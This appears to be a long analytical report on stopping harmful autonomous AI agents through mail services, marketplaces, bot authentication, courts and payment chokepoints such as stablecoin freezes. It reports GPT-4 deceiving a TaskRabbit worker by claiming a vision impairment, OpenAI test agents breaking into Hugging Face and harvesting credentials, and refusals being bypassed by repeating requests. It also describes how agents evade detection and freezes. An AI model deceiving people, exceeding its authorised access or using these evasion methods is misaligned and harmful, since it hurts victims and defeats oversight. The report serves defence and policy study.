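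## Refusing the agent at the services it acts on

The copies of the laptop agent on rented servers never pass through an app store, but the offers they send still have to reach somebody's inbox. The recipient's mail service can refuse the offers without knowing which model wrote them, where the agent runs or who operates it.

Almost everything an agent does to other people depends on a counterparty. A purchase needs a seller that takes the order, a login needs a site that accepts the password, and an intrusion succeeds only if the target's computers carry out a command they should have rejected. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, uses a blockchain name and keeps their money in a private wallet avoids several companies that could stop the agent, but mail services, shops and websites can still refuse it.

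Refusal is not always possible. An agent can write malware or generate abusive images for its operator without contacting anyone. Some programs on public blockchains carry out any transaction with a valid signature, and nobody can stop a particular agent from using them if their developers built in no way to exclude users.

### What a service can do

Suppose the laptop agent also tries to sell through an online marketplace. The marketplace and the mail services have several options short of a complete ban.

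| Measure | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A mail service rejects everything from the agent's domain | The agent can send from another domain |
| Demand proof of identity | The marketplace asks for the seller's company registration | The operator may have somebody else's documents |
| Limit | A mail service accepts 50 messages an hour from an unfamiliar sender | Those 50 still arrive |
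| Delay | The marketplace holds a new seller's first listing for a day while staff look at it | Honest sellers wait too |
| Require a human | The marketplace telephones the seller | The operator, or someone the operator pays, can answer |
| Reverse | The marketplace deletes the listing and cancels open orders | It can't recover deposits that buyers paid elsewhere |

Large mail services combine several of these. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to prove that the mail comes from the domain it names and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. If the laptop agent sent all 24,000 of its daily offers to such accounts, about 72 complaints a day would put it over the limit.

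A service also has to decide how sure it must be before it refuses somebody. Let p be the probability that an order is fraudulent, L the loss if it is, and g the profit if it is honest. Refusing makes sense when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × g, which means when

p > g / (g + L)

A shop that earns €20 on an honest order and loses €500 on a fraudulent one should refuse any order with more than a 3.8% chance of fraud (20/520). Among orders at that threshold, it turns away 25 honest customers for every fraudster. If it holds each parcel for a day so staff can cancel most fraudulent orders, the average loss might fall to €30, which would raise the threshold to 40%. A service that can delay or reverse an action can therefore refuse far fewer honest people.

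### Telling agents from people

Most sites first check the label a visitor declares, which is easy to copy. According to the AI Agent Index (2025), there are no established standards for how agents should behave on the web, and developers have explicitly designed some agents to bypass anti-bot protections and browse like a person.

Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group has been developing since 2025, replaces the label with a cryptographic signature.

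1. The agent's developer creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. With each request, the agent sends a signature and the address of the public key. The signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
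4. The site applies whatever rule it has set for that developer's agents.

A program without the private key can't produce the signature. A dishonest site can't pass the request on to another site, because the signature names the one site it was made for. As with ANP's identifiers, if a registrar suspends the domain that hosts the public key, the signature stops working once sites' saved copies of the key expire.

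A valid signature identifies the developer, but not the user or the user's intentions. A shop that receives a fraudulent order from ChatGPT Agent can ask OpenAI to find the account, or it can refuse every request with OpenAI's signature, which would also turn away every honest customer who uses the agent. A missing signature is even less informative, because people's browsers don't normally sign requests. To exclude agents that hide, a site still has to recognize them by their behavior.

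Sites try to detect agents by checking how quickly a visitor moves between pages, how the mouse moves, and whether the internet address belongs to a home or a data center. These checks work better against agents on servers than against agents in the user's own browser, which have the same address and login as the user and may take turns with the user on a single page.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to screen out programs, now do this badly. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 of them. On puzzles with distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and got 50% to 84% right, while published automated solvers took less than a second and got 99.8% right. A site that refused everyone who failed would have refused many people and almost none of these solvers.

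An agent can also get a person to pass the test for it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside researchers tested whether the model could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. The researchers carried out steps the model couldn't do itself, so the experiment is weak evidence of what it could have done alone, but better evidence that an answer from a human doesn't mean a human is in charge.

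Sites can still recognize some agents that don't identify themselves. Meta launched Muse, an assistant that shops and makes bookings for its users, on September 8, 2026. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20, even though it complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse runs inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. If those machines are in Meta's data centers, Amazon may have recognized Muse from their IP addresses alone.

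### The Hugging Face intrusion from the defender's side

When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had only the intruders' behavior to go on. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to a timeline Fortune (2026) compiled from Hugging Face's dates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents got in through the system that processes user-uploaded datasets, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they had administrator rights on several clusters in under 13 hours.

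Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it noticed the intrusion by connecting several of them. It then closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it didn't know which model had driven the agents, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight. OpenAI contacted the company that day without realizing that its own agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realized this was the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

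By the time Hugging Face stopped them, the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for its services. The company found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. On July 16 it was still working out whether they had reached any customer data. Revoking a credential makes it useless, but it can't undo an intruder's earlier access to data.

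Detection took much longer than it should have. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed detection. Fortune reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions and that most of them failed, which left plenty of evidence. A defense that refused 99.9% of those actions would still have let about 18 through, so refusing them one at a time would not have been enough. A service that counts refusals can treat a burst of them as a warning and cut off the visitor before an attempt succeeds.

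Model providers' safeguards hindered the investigation. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack log with language models, but the hosted models it tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. Hugging Face makes money from open-weight models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but the problem is real. A filter based on the text of a request can't easily distinguish an attack's victim from the attacker.

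Hugging Face may not have been the only company affected. In a July 29 update, OpenAI (2026) said outside advisers were helping it confirm what the agents had done at Hugging Face and what effect they had on other third parties.

### When an excluded program goes to court

A service can usually block an agent without going to court. Courts get involved when someone gets around the block or sues to have it lifted. American courts were deciding such cases long before AI agents existed.

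In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), the defendant ran a site that compared prices across online auctions. Its programs visited eBay about 100,000 times a day, and when eBay blocked their addresses, Bidder's Edge routed them through other computers. eBay sued for trespass to chattels, an old legal claim for interfering with someone's belongings, in this case eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge accounted for only about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but the judge ordered it to stop, reasoning that otherwise others would do the same and together they could overload the site.

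California's Supreme Court narrowed this claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The court ruled four to three that this was not trespass, because the messages had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. Intel's real complaint was about their content. The laptop agent's offers would probably not be trespass either, since a few emails to each firm would not burden its servers, so the victims would have to sue for fraud instead.

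Later cases were decided under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Power Ventures violated the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook users had given it permission. The Supreme Court read the law more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or intruder* (2026), someone who is allowed to open a file does not violate the law by using its contents for an improper purpose.

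In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn temporarily lost the right to block hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their own staff. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop in 2017 and blocked it, hiQ sued, and a court ordered LinkedIn to lift the block. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2019 and again in 2022, on the view that collecting publicly available data was not access without authorization under the anti-hacking law. But the lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022, five years after the dispute began, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

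### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon is now attempting something similar. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity over the Comet browser, whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge barred the assistant from customers' accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect. The Ninth Circuit threw the order out on August 4.

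The decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's own computer, and its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains. Amazon argued that because those servers steer the assistant, its actions are Perplexity's own. Perplexity compared the assistant to the browser feature that fills in a customer's address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*.

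The judges sided with Perplexity. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their view that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That meant the customer had accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading.

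The court confined its ruling to "access" under the anti-hacking laws and to the evidence before it. It left other claims open and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, points out that Amazon might end up suing its own customers, which would be awkward. He also notes that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. A developer that does enough to help its users may itself become responsible, but the court didn't specify how much help that takes.

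On September 10, an appeals court again rejected Amazon's request to block Perplexity, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. In the latest ruling, issued by December 1, the judge dropped part of the lawsuit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). If the assistant on those devices reaches Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the reasoning in the August ruling wouldn't cover it.

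The case continues, and for now no injunction keeps Comet off Amazon. Amazon may still block Comet by technical means if it can recognize it. It blocked Muse this way after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who send Muse to Amazon see a message that using an unauthorized agent violates the conditions they agreed to. Amazon argues that agents need its consent, just as food delivery apps need a restaurant's consent before they take orders for it.

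Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse shopping agents, since it sells advertising and builds its own agents. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's response that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. A shop could also reasonably refuse agents for their pricing errors alone. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained in April that shopping agents often get prices wrong, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

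These cases would be little help on the first day to anyone trying to stop the laptop agent. The August ruling wouldn't protect its operator, who is both its user and its developer, but a lawsuit needs a defendant and the operator has vanished. The mail services and the marketplace can refuse the agent immediately.

### What refusal leaves to others

A large mail service that blocks the laptop agent protects all its customers, whereas a single firm that does so protects only itself. If the service handles mail for 30% of the recipients, it can stop 30% of the offers. Many mail servers also consult shared blocklists, such as those of the nonprofit Spamhaus, so a listed sender is refused by many servers at once. Mistaken listings spread the same way, and an honest firm that shares an address with a spammer may find that its invoices no longer arrive.

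Small services have little to share. Hugging Face had a security team, language models to sort its alerts, hardware to run a large model, and outside forensic specialists. A family hotel with a booking form has none of these. It can hire Cloudflare or a similar company to filter visitors to its website, but that company then decides in practice which agents get in, at that hotel and thousands of others.

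Stricter checks would catch more agents but also burden people who have good reasons not to identify themselves. Someone who hides their address from an abusive former partner, or reads the news through Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, can look a lot like an agent that is hiding. Some people with poor eyesight also fail CAPTCHAs.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer such as a government would check once that an applicant is a real person. The applicant could then prove this to any site without revealing who they are, and the site could limit each person to one account, which would make it much harder for a single operator to run hundreds. But a holder could sell the credential or lend it to an agent, people without identity documents might not get one, and the issuer could shut a person out of many sites by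 withdrawing theirs.

A site can avoid some of these drawbacks by asking for proof only at the step where harm can occur. The marketplace could let anyone browse, including agents that don't identify themselves, and check identity only when somebody wants to publish a listing or take a deposit.

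## Stopping payments to and from agents

If the laptop agent loses the stablecoin deposits it uses to pay its bills, it will eventually lose its servers, model and email service too. Cutting off the deposits works only if the agent pays its own bills.

### Following a deposit

Suppose a small firm agrees to pay a $300 deposit.

1. The firm owns no stablecoins, so it opens an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, proves its identity and transfers $300 from its bank. The bank can block the transfer, and the exchange can turn the firm away.
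2. The firm asks the exchange to send the tokens to the agent's wallet, which is an address on a blockchain. The exchange can refuse if it knows that others have reported the address.
3. The tokens arrive, and their issuer can freeze them. If a company keeps the wallet's key and signs payments for the agent, it can refuse to sign. If the agent's program holds the key, no such company exists.
4. The agent pays its hosts. A host that accepts stablecoins can turn down the payment. For a host that accepts only cards, the agent needs a card that draws on the wallet, and the card company can cancel it.
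5. The operator sends the profit to an exchange, sells the tokens and withdraws ordinary money to a bank. The exchange and the bank can each freeze the money, and they normally know the account holder's name.

An agent that spends only tokens can skip the last step, and it doesn't need customers. Truth Terminal had an investor, and the Spore.fun agents sold their tokens through decentralized exchanges, which are blockchain programs with no staff who could close an account. An agent that sells tokens this way depends on strangers continuing to buy them.

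### x402, a payment system without accounts

The payment protocol x402 lets a program pay for a single web request. It is named after 402, a long-unused web status code that means "payment required".

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent pays a seller. The agent requests something, and the seller's server replies with the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay. The agent's program signs an authorization for that transfer and repeats the request. The seller passes the authorization to a facilitator, a company that checks it. Once the seller has done the work, the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee, and the seller then sends the result.

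The wallet's signature is the only identification in this exchange. The agent needs no account or name, and its program can create a new wallet at no cost. Unlike a card payment, the transfer cannot be reversed through a dispute procedure.

The facilitator can refuse a payment before it goes through. According to *Facilitator*, a page in Coinbase's developer documentation, Coinbase's service declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. But it never holds the money, and sellers don't have to use it. Fireblocks' *x402 facilitator overview* describes open-source software that a seller can use to run its own facilitator. Because the seller chooses the facilitator, an agent that Coinbase turns away has to find a different seller or pay from a different wallet.

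Changing wallets is enough to evade the simplest checks. Privy, which provides wallets for apps, explains in *Block x402 payments to sanctioned addresses* how an app can refuse to sign payments to listed addresses. It warns that a list of known addresses misses new ones and indirect links to listed ones. Screening companies try to find these by following tokens from wallet to wallet.

Facilitators look like a strong control point because there are few of them. Wang and colleagues tested 15 that together handled 99% of x402 transactions. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the largest facilitator relayed 64% of payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, and 68% on Solana.

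These percentages are weak evidence of how many agents depend on a facilitator, because most of the payments don't seem to be purchases. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to June 23, 2026. They traced which wallets had funded which others and used those links to sort the payments.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
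|---|---|---|
| From a wallet to itself, or within a group that no money left | 21% | 54% |
| Between wallets that the researchers linked, mostly through a shared source of funds | 64% | 17% |
| To a wallet outside any linked group | 15% | 29% |

The researchers could trace only $187,861, about $670 a day, to a service they could name. Their upper limit for genuine purchases is $20.3 million. The range is wide because a company that funds many customers' wallets looks the same on the blockchain as someone trading with themselves, and because some unnamed recipients may be real businesses. Even so, cutting every harmful agent off from x402 would probably stop very few of them at present.

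Ling and colleagues' method may help investigators more than their totals. In one group, a single wallet sent 40 or 50 USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle, to each of 337 others. Nearly all the money those wallets paid out returned to the first wallet. If somebody ran hundreds of laptop agents this way, investigators would find wallets that no victim had reported through the shared source. Three wallets that made 27 million payments to themselves had received their first funds from the exchanges Binance and Gate, which may know whose accounts the money came from.

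### The card networks' agent schemes

Visa and Mastercard start from the opposite assumption, that an agent should be registered before it pays.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay on their users' behalf. Under its acceptance framework, a merchant's content delivery network, such as Cloudflare, checks the agent's signature using Web Bot Auth and can block agents that Mastercard hasn't approved. An approved agent enters a substitute for the card number in the merchant's existing checkout form.

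Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, that October. The protocol also uses signatures to let merchants recognize agents that Visa has approved. To offer such agents, a company must become an approved participant, meet Visa's security requirements and join the Visa Agent Registry Service, which Visa uses to validate the signatures.

| Payment method | What the payer must present | Who can refuse | Can the payer dispute it later? |
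|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | A signature from a wallet that holds the tokens | The seller, its facilitator, the token's issuer | No |
| Card networks' agent schemes | A registered agent's signature and a customer's card | The network, the card's bank, the seller | Usually |
| Card number typed into a form | Card details, sometimes also a code sent to the cardholder | The card's bank, the seller's bank, the seller | Usually |

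Under the agent schemes, the customer's bank can block a card, which stops that customer's agent from paying with it. The network can also withdraw an agent company's registration, but this would affect all of the company's customers.

A harmful agent is unlikely to register with the schemes. It can enter its operator's card number or a stolen one into an ordinary payment form, and the schemes can't prevent this as long as merchants accept such payments from unregistered visitors. The schemes also check agents that buy, whereas the laptop agent mostly sells. To accept cards, it would need a merchant account with a bank that collects card payments for it.

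### Closing merchant accounts

The best evidence that payment is a bottleneck comes from research on merchant accounts. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) found that three banks handled the payments for 95% of spam-advertised goods. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, identified the sellers behind them and placed test orders. Only 13 banks processed 76 of these purchases.

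Other suppliers were also concentrated, with a single registrar accounting for almost 40% of the advertised domains. But banks were harder to replace. Spammers could buy new domains for under $1 each, while the researchers found no provider that would open a merchant account in less than five days. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that American banks refuse to settle certain card payments with the banks that served spammers. They thought a list of these banks could be updated faster than spammers could find new ones.

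In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when accounts closed. They placed 429 successful orders over two years with 25 pharmacy programs and 15 programs selling counterfeit software. During that time, brand owners made their own test purchases, traced the bank and complained to the card network. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

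The researchers then looked at the next purchase from the same program.

| Next purchase | After accounts that drew no complaint | After accounts that drew complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 of 185 (36%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Went through another bank | 84 of 185 (45%) | 33 of 48 (69%) |
| None succeeded | 34 of 185 (18%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks but barely changed the share that stopped selling, which was 21% after a complaint and 18% without one. For pharmacies, the share was lower after a complaint (13%) than without one (18%), though the complaint group had only 32 accounts.

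The results differed for counterfeit software, where 6 of 16 accounts with complaints led to no further sales, compared with 8 of 44 without. One large software company had pursued every program at once and complained about each new account as it appeared, so banks had little reason to accept these sellers. A forum member wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", OEM being the trade's name for such software. The sample is again small, but reports from inside the programs suggested the same thing.

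Sellers who found another bank still lost money in the switch. Banks commonly hold back about 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. Some sellers began to demand identity documents to keep out investigators, and lost customers as a result. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of its orders went through. Other sellers disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, or stopped selling the brand whose owner had complained.

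Some turned to Bitcoin, but without success, according to McCoy and colleagues. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found a similar result in the leaked records of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for paying customers. After vDOS lost access to PayPal, customers who had used conventional payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

### How far the spam evidence applies to agents

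The evidence applies well to an agent that sells to the public by card. It needs a merchant account, and software can't remove the bank's delay in opening one. The laptop agent avoids banks by asking for stablecoins, but if its victims behave like vDOS customers, it loses many of them. A small firm buying laptops would probably prefer to pay by card.

That reluctance may disappear when the buyer is also an agent. A program with a funded wallet can pay in USDC as easily as by card, and if x402 or a similar protocol becomes common, an agent could sell to other agents without a bank. Ling and colleagues' figures suggest that this market is still tiny.

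An agent can also replace a wallet much more easily than a spammer could replace a bank, because it can create a new address in less than a second. Stablecoins are at least as concentrated as spam payments were, since Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC make up most of the market, but a freeze locks only the money in one wallet and doesn't stop the agent from receiving more at another. To have an effect like the software campaign's, an issuer would have to follow the agent to each new address.

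### How an issuer freezes an address

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. The issuers of USDT and USDC hold keys that let them add an address to a blocklist. The program then rejects any transfer of tokens out of that address. This works even if the agent keeps its own key in a sealed processor, because the program rejects the transfer although the agent has signed it.

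The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, makes this ability a condition of issuing stablecoins in the United States. An issuer must be able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens, and must do so when it receives a lawful order that identifies the tokens or accounts. The Act also brings issuers under the anti-money-laundering rules that apply to banks, and it bars exchanges from offering Americans a foreign stablecoin whose issuer won't obey such orders. It takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Circle and Tether could already freeze tokens before the Act, so it may mainly prevent a licensed competitor from offering a stablecoin that nobody can freeze. The Act gives fraud victims no right to demand a freeze, so the laptop agent's victims would have to persuade the police or a court to act, or hope that the issuer does so voluntarily.

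Tether has used this power far more than Circle. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $3.3 billion that Tether froze at more than 7,000 addresses between 2023 and 2025, compared with about $109 million that Circle froze at fewer than 400. This is partly because Tether's coin, USDT, is larger and criminals use it more, but Tether also often acts on police requests, while Circle generally waits for a legal order. The average frozen address held several hundred thousand dollars with either issuer. A few very large seizures probably raise that average, but a wallet with a few thousand dollars in laptop deposits may still be a low priority.

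A freeze takes effect within minutes once the issuer acts. The delay before that is much harder to measure, because a blockchain records when a freeze happens but not when somebody requested it. Tether's procedure has also given owners a warning, because its staff submitted a freeze as a public transaction that others then had to confirm. AMLBot estimated in 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million between the two steps. An unattended agent would miss this warning unless it was programmed to watch for it.

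### Tokens that nobody can freeze

Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer, so nobody can put an address on a blocked list. An agent can exchange its stablecoins for ether on a decentralized exchange within about a minute, leaving no stablecoins at its address for the issuer to freeze.

The agent then holds a currency whose value may fall sharply before its bills are due. Few hosts or model providers accept it directly, so the agent usually has to convert it back, and a stablecoin issuer, card company or exchange can then refuse again. Licensed exchanges must identify their customers, and many use software to trace where incoming tokens have been. An operator can look for an exchange that does neither, much as spammers looked for tolerant banks.

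### Tornado Cash and the limits of sanctions

Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum that pools users' deposits, is an example of a government trying to cut off a program instead of a person. Users can withdraw the amount they deposited to a new address by proving cryptographically that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change the core programs.

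On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Americans could no longer deal with it. GitHub suspended the developers' accounts, the project's website went down, and Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC at the listed addresses. Tether did not freeze the addresses, saying no law enforcement agency had asked it to. The analysis company Chainalysis found that deposits fell 68% in the next 30 days. Tornado Cash's programs kept running, and people who knew how to reach them without the website continued to use them.

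Several users sued with Coinbase's support. On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law lets the government block the property of foreign persons, and the court held that unchangeable programs are not property because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025. Prosecutors had also charged the developers, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

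This ruling protects very few AI agents. An agent's program normally runs on somebody's machine, and its tokens are property, so the Treasury could still list its wallet if it belonged to a foreign person. The ruling would matter if an agent used unchangeable programs to hold or move its money. Even then, the 68% drop suggests that sanctions can deter many users by acting on the companies around a program. The drop doesn't show how many of the remaining users were the criminals the Treasury wanted to stop.

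### Which agents run out of money

An agent that loses income can continue until its savings are gone. If R is its reserve, c its daily costs and i its remaining daily income, it can pay its bills for

T = R / (c − i)

days, provided that i is less than c. If income still covers costs, it never runs out.

Suppose the laptop agent spends $40 a day, has $1,200 saved and receives three $300 deposits a day. If exchanges blocked all its deposits, it would last another 30 days. If they blocked 90%, it would still receive $90 a day and could continue indefinitely. They would have to block more than 95.6% to push its income below $40 a day. The agent is hard to bankrupt because its costs are so low. A human fraudster might give up after losing 90% of the profit, but an unattended program can keep running as long as it covers its costs.

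Freezing an agent's wallet also cuts off its reserve funds. If the agent has only one wallet and nobody to set up another, the freeze may end its operation when the next bill is due.

Stopping payments would not have helped during the July intrusion at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was paying for the agents' computing and the attack lasted less than five days. It also does little against agents that run on their operator's money. A bank can cancel the operator's card, but the operator can use another, and closing the model or hosting account is quicker.

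A freeze on the laptop agent's tokens is worth requesting even after its servers are down. Tether can destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to their rightful owner, so a freeze is one of the few measures that could return some of the victims' deposits.

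## Judging whether a locally run model puts an agent out of reach

Without income, the laptop agent would use up its savings in 30 days, mostly on its model and servers. If its operator ran the program and an open-weight model on a home computer instead, the agent might spend $2 a day, on its email account and domain, rather than $40, and the same savings would last 600 days. No model provider or hosting company could then cut it off.

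Cases like this are the basis of an argument that the design of agent protocols has no bearing on whether anyone can halt an agent. It has four steps:

1. To halt an agent, somebody has to stop its model or its program.
2. Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.
3. An outsider therefore cannot halt an agent that runs on its operator's own machine, whatever protocol it uses.
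4. The design of agent protocols therefore makes no difference to halting agents.

The claim about downloaded weights is right, but the claim about what it takes to stop an agent is wrong, because an agent can lose its ability to do harm while its model and program keep running. Both conclusions depend on the second claim.

### Weights that nobody can recall

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to deal with misuse by monitoring use, banning users or withdrawing the model.

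Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a poor replacement, because people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

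Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could not verify the deletion of a model even if its developer had never released it. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and a developer could keep one without other governments knowing. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading but could not be sure that nobody had passed on a copy.

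A license gives the developer some control over companies that obey the law. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Internal use is exempt, and the laptop agent's operator would ignore the license anyway.

A developer can therefore withdraw a model on its own only before it publishes the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. For up to 11 days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model from everyone. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarizes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, though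 increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews.

### The memory a model needs

Downloading the weights doesn't guarantee that somebody can run them. The computer has to hold them in memory, and the amount is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model. People who run models at home commonly compress each parameter to 4 bits, with some loss of quality. A model with one trillion parameters then needs 10¹² × 4 / 8 bytes, or 500 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming GPU, has 32 GB, so the parameters alone would take 16 cards. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, put the price of a card at just under $2,500, so 16 would cost almost $40,000.

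| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | RTX 5090 cards needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-Max, small version | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 18 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, large version | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

These are minimums, because the GPU also has to hold the text that the model is working on. Epoch AI calculated that a single RTX 5090 can run a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, allowing about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens of text and 2 GB for other software. An agent program that resends a long history at every step needs more memory. At 20,000 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate for the text rises to about 16 GB, which by the same arithmetic reduces the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters.

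An operator can run a larger model than this by compressing it further, which makes its answers worse, or by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, which makes it slower. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token (Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion), so the slowdown may be tolerable.

A patient fraudster can still use a slow model. Suppose a home computer produced five tokens a second and each offer took 300 tokens. It would write one offer a minute, or 1,440 a day, compared with 24,000 a day from the two copies on rented servers. The slower hardware would cut the number of offers by 94% without anyone acting against the fraud, but the fraud would continue.

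### How far open-weight models trail

Local models would be less of a problem if they were much weaker than hosted ones. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag, the time since a closed model first matched a given open-weight model's score.

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models on its own index, which combines many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The Epoch AI analysis *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (AISI and Barry) looked only at hacking ability.

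| Open-weight models | What the tests covered | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release | Raschka |
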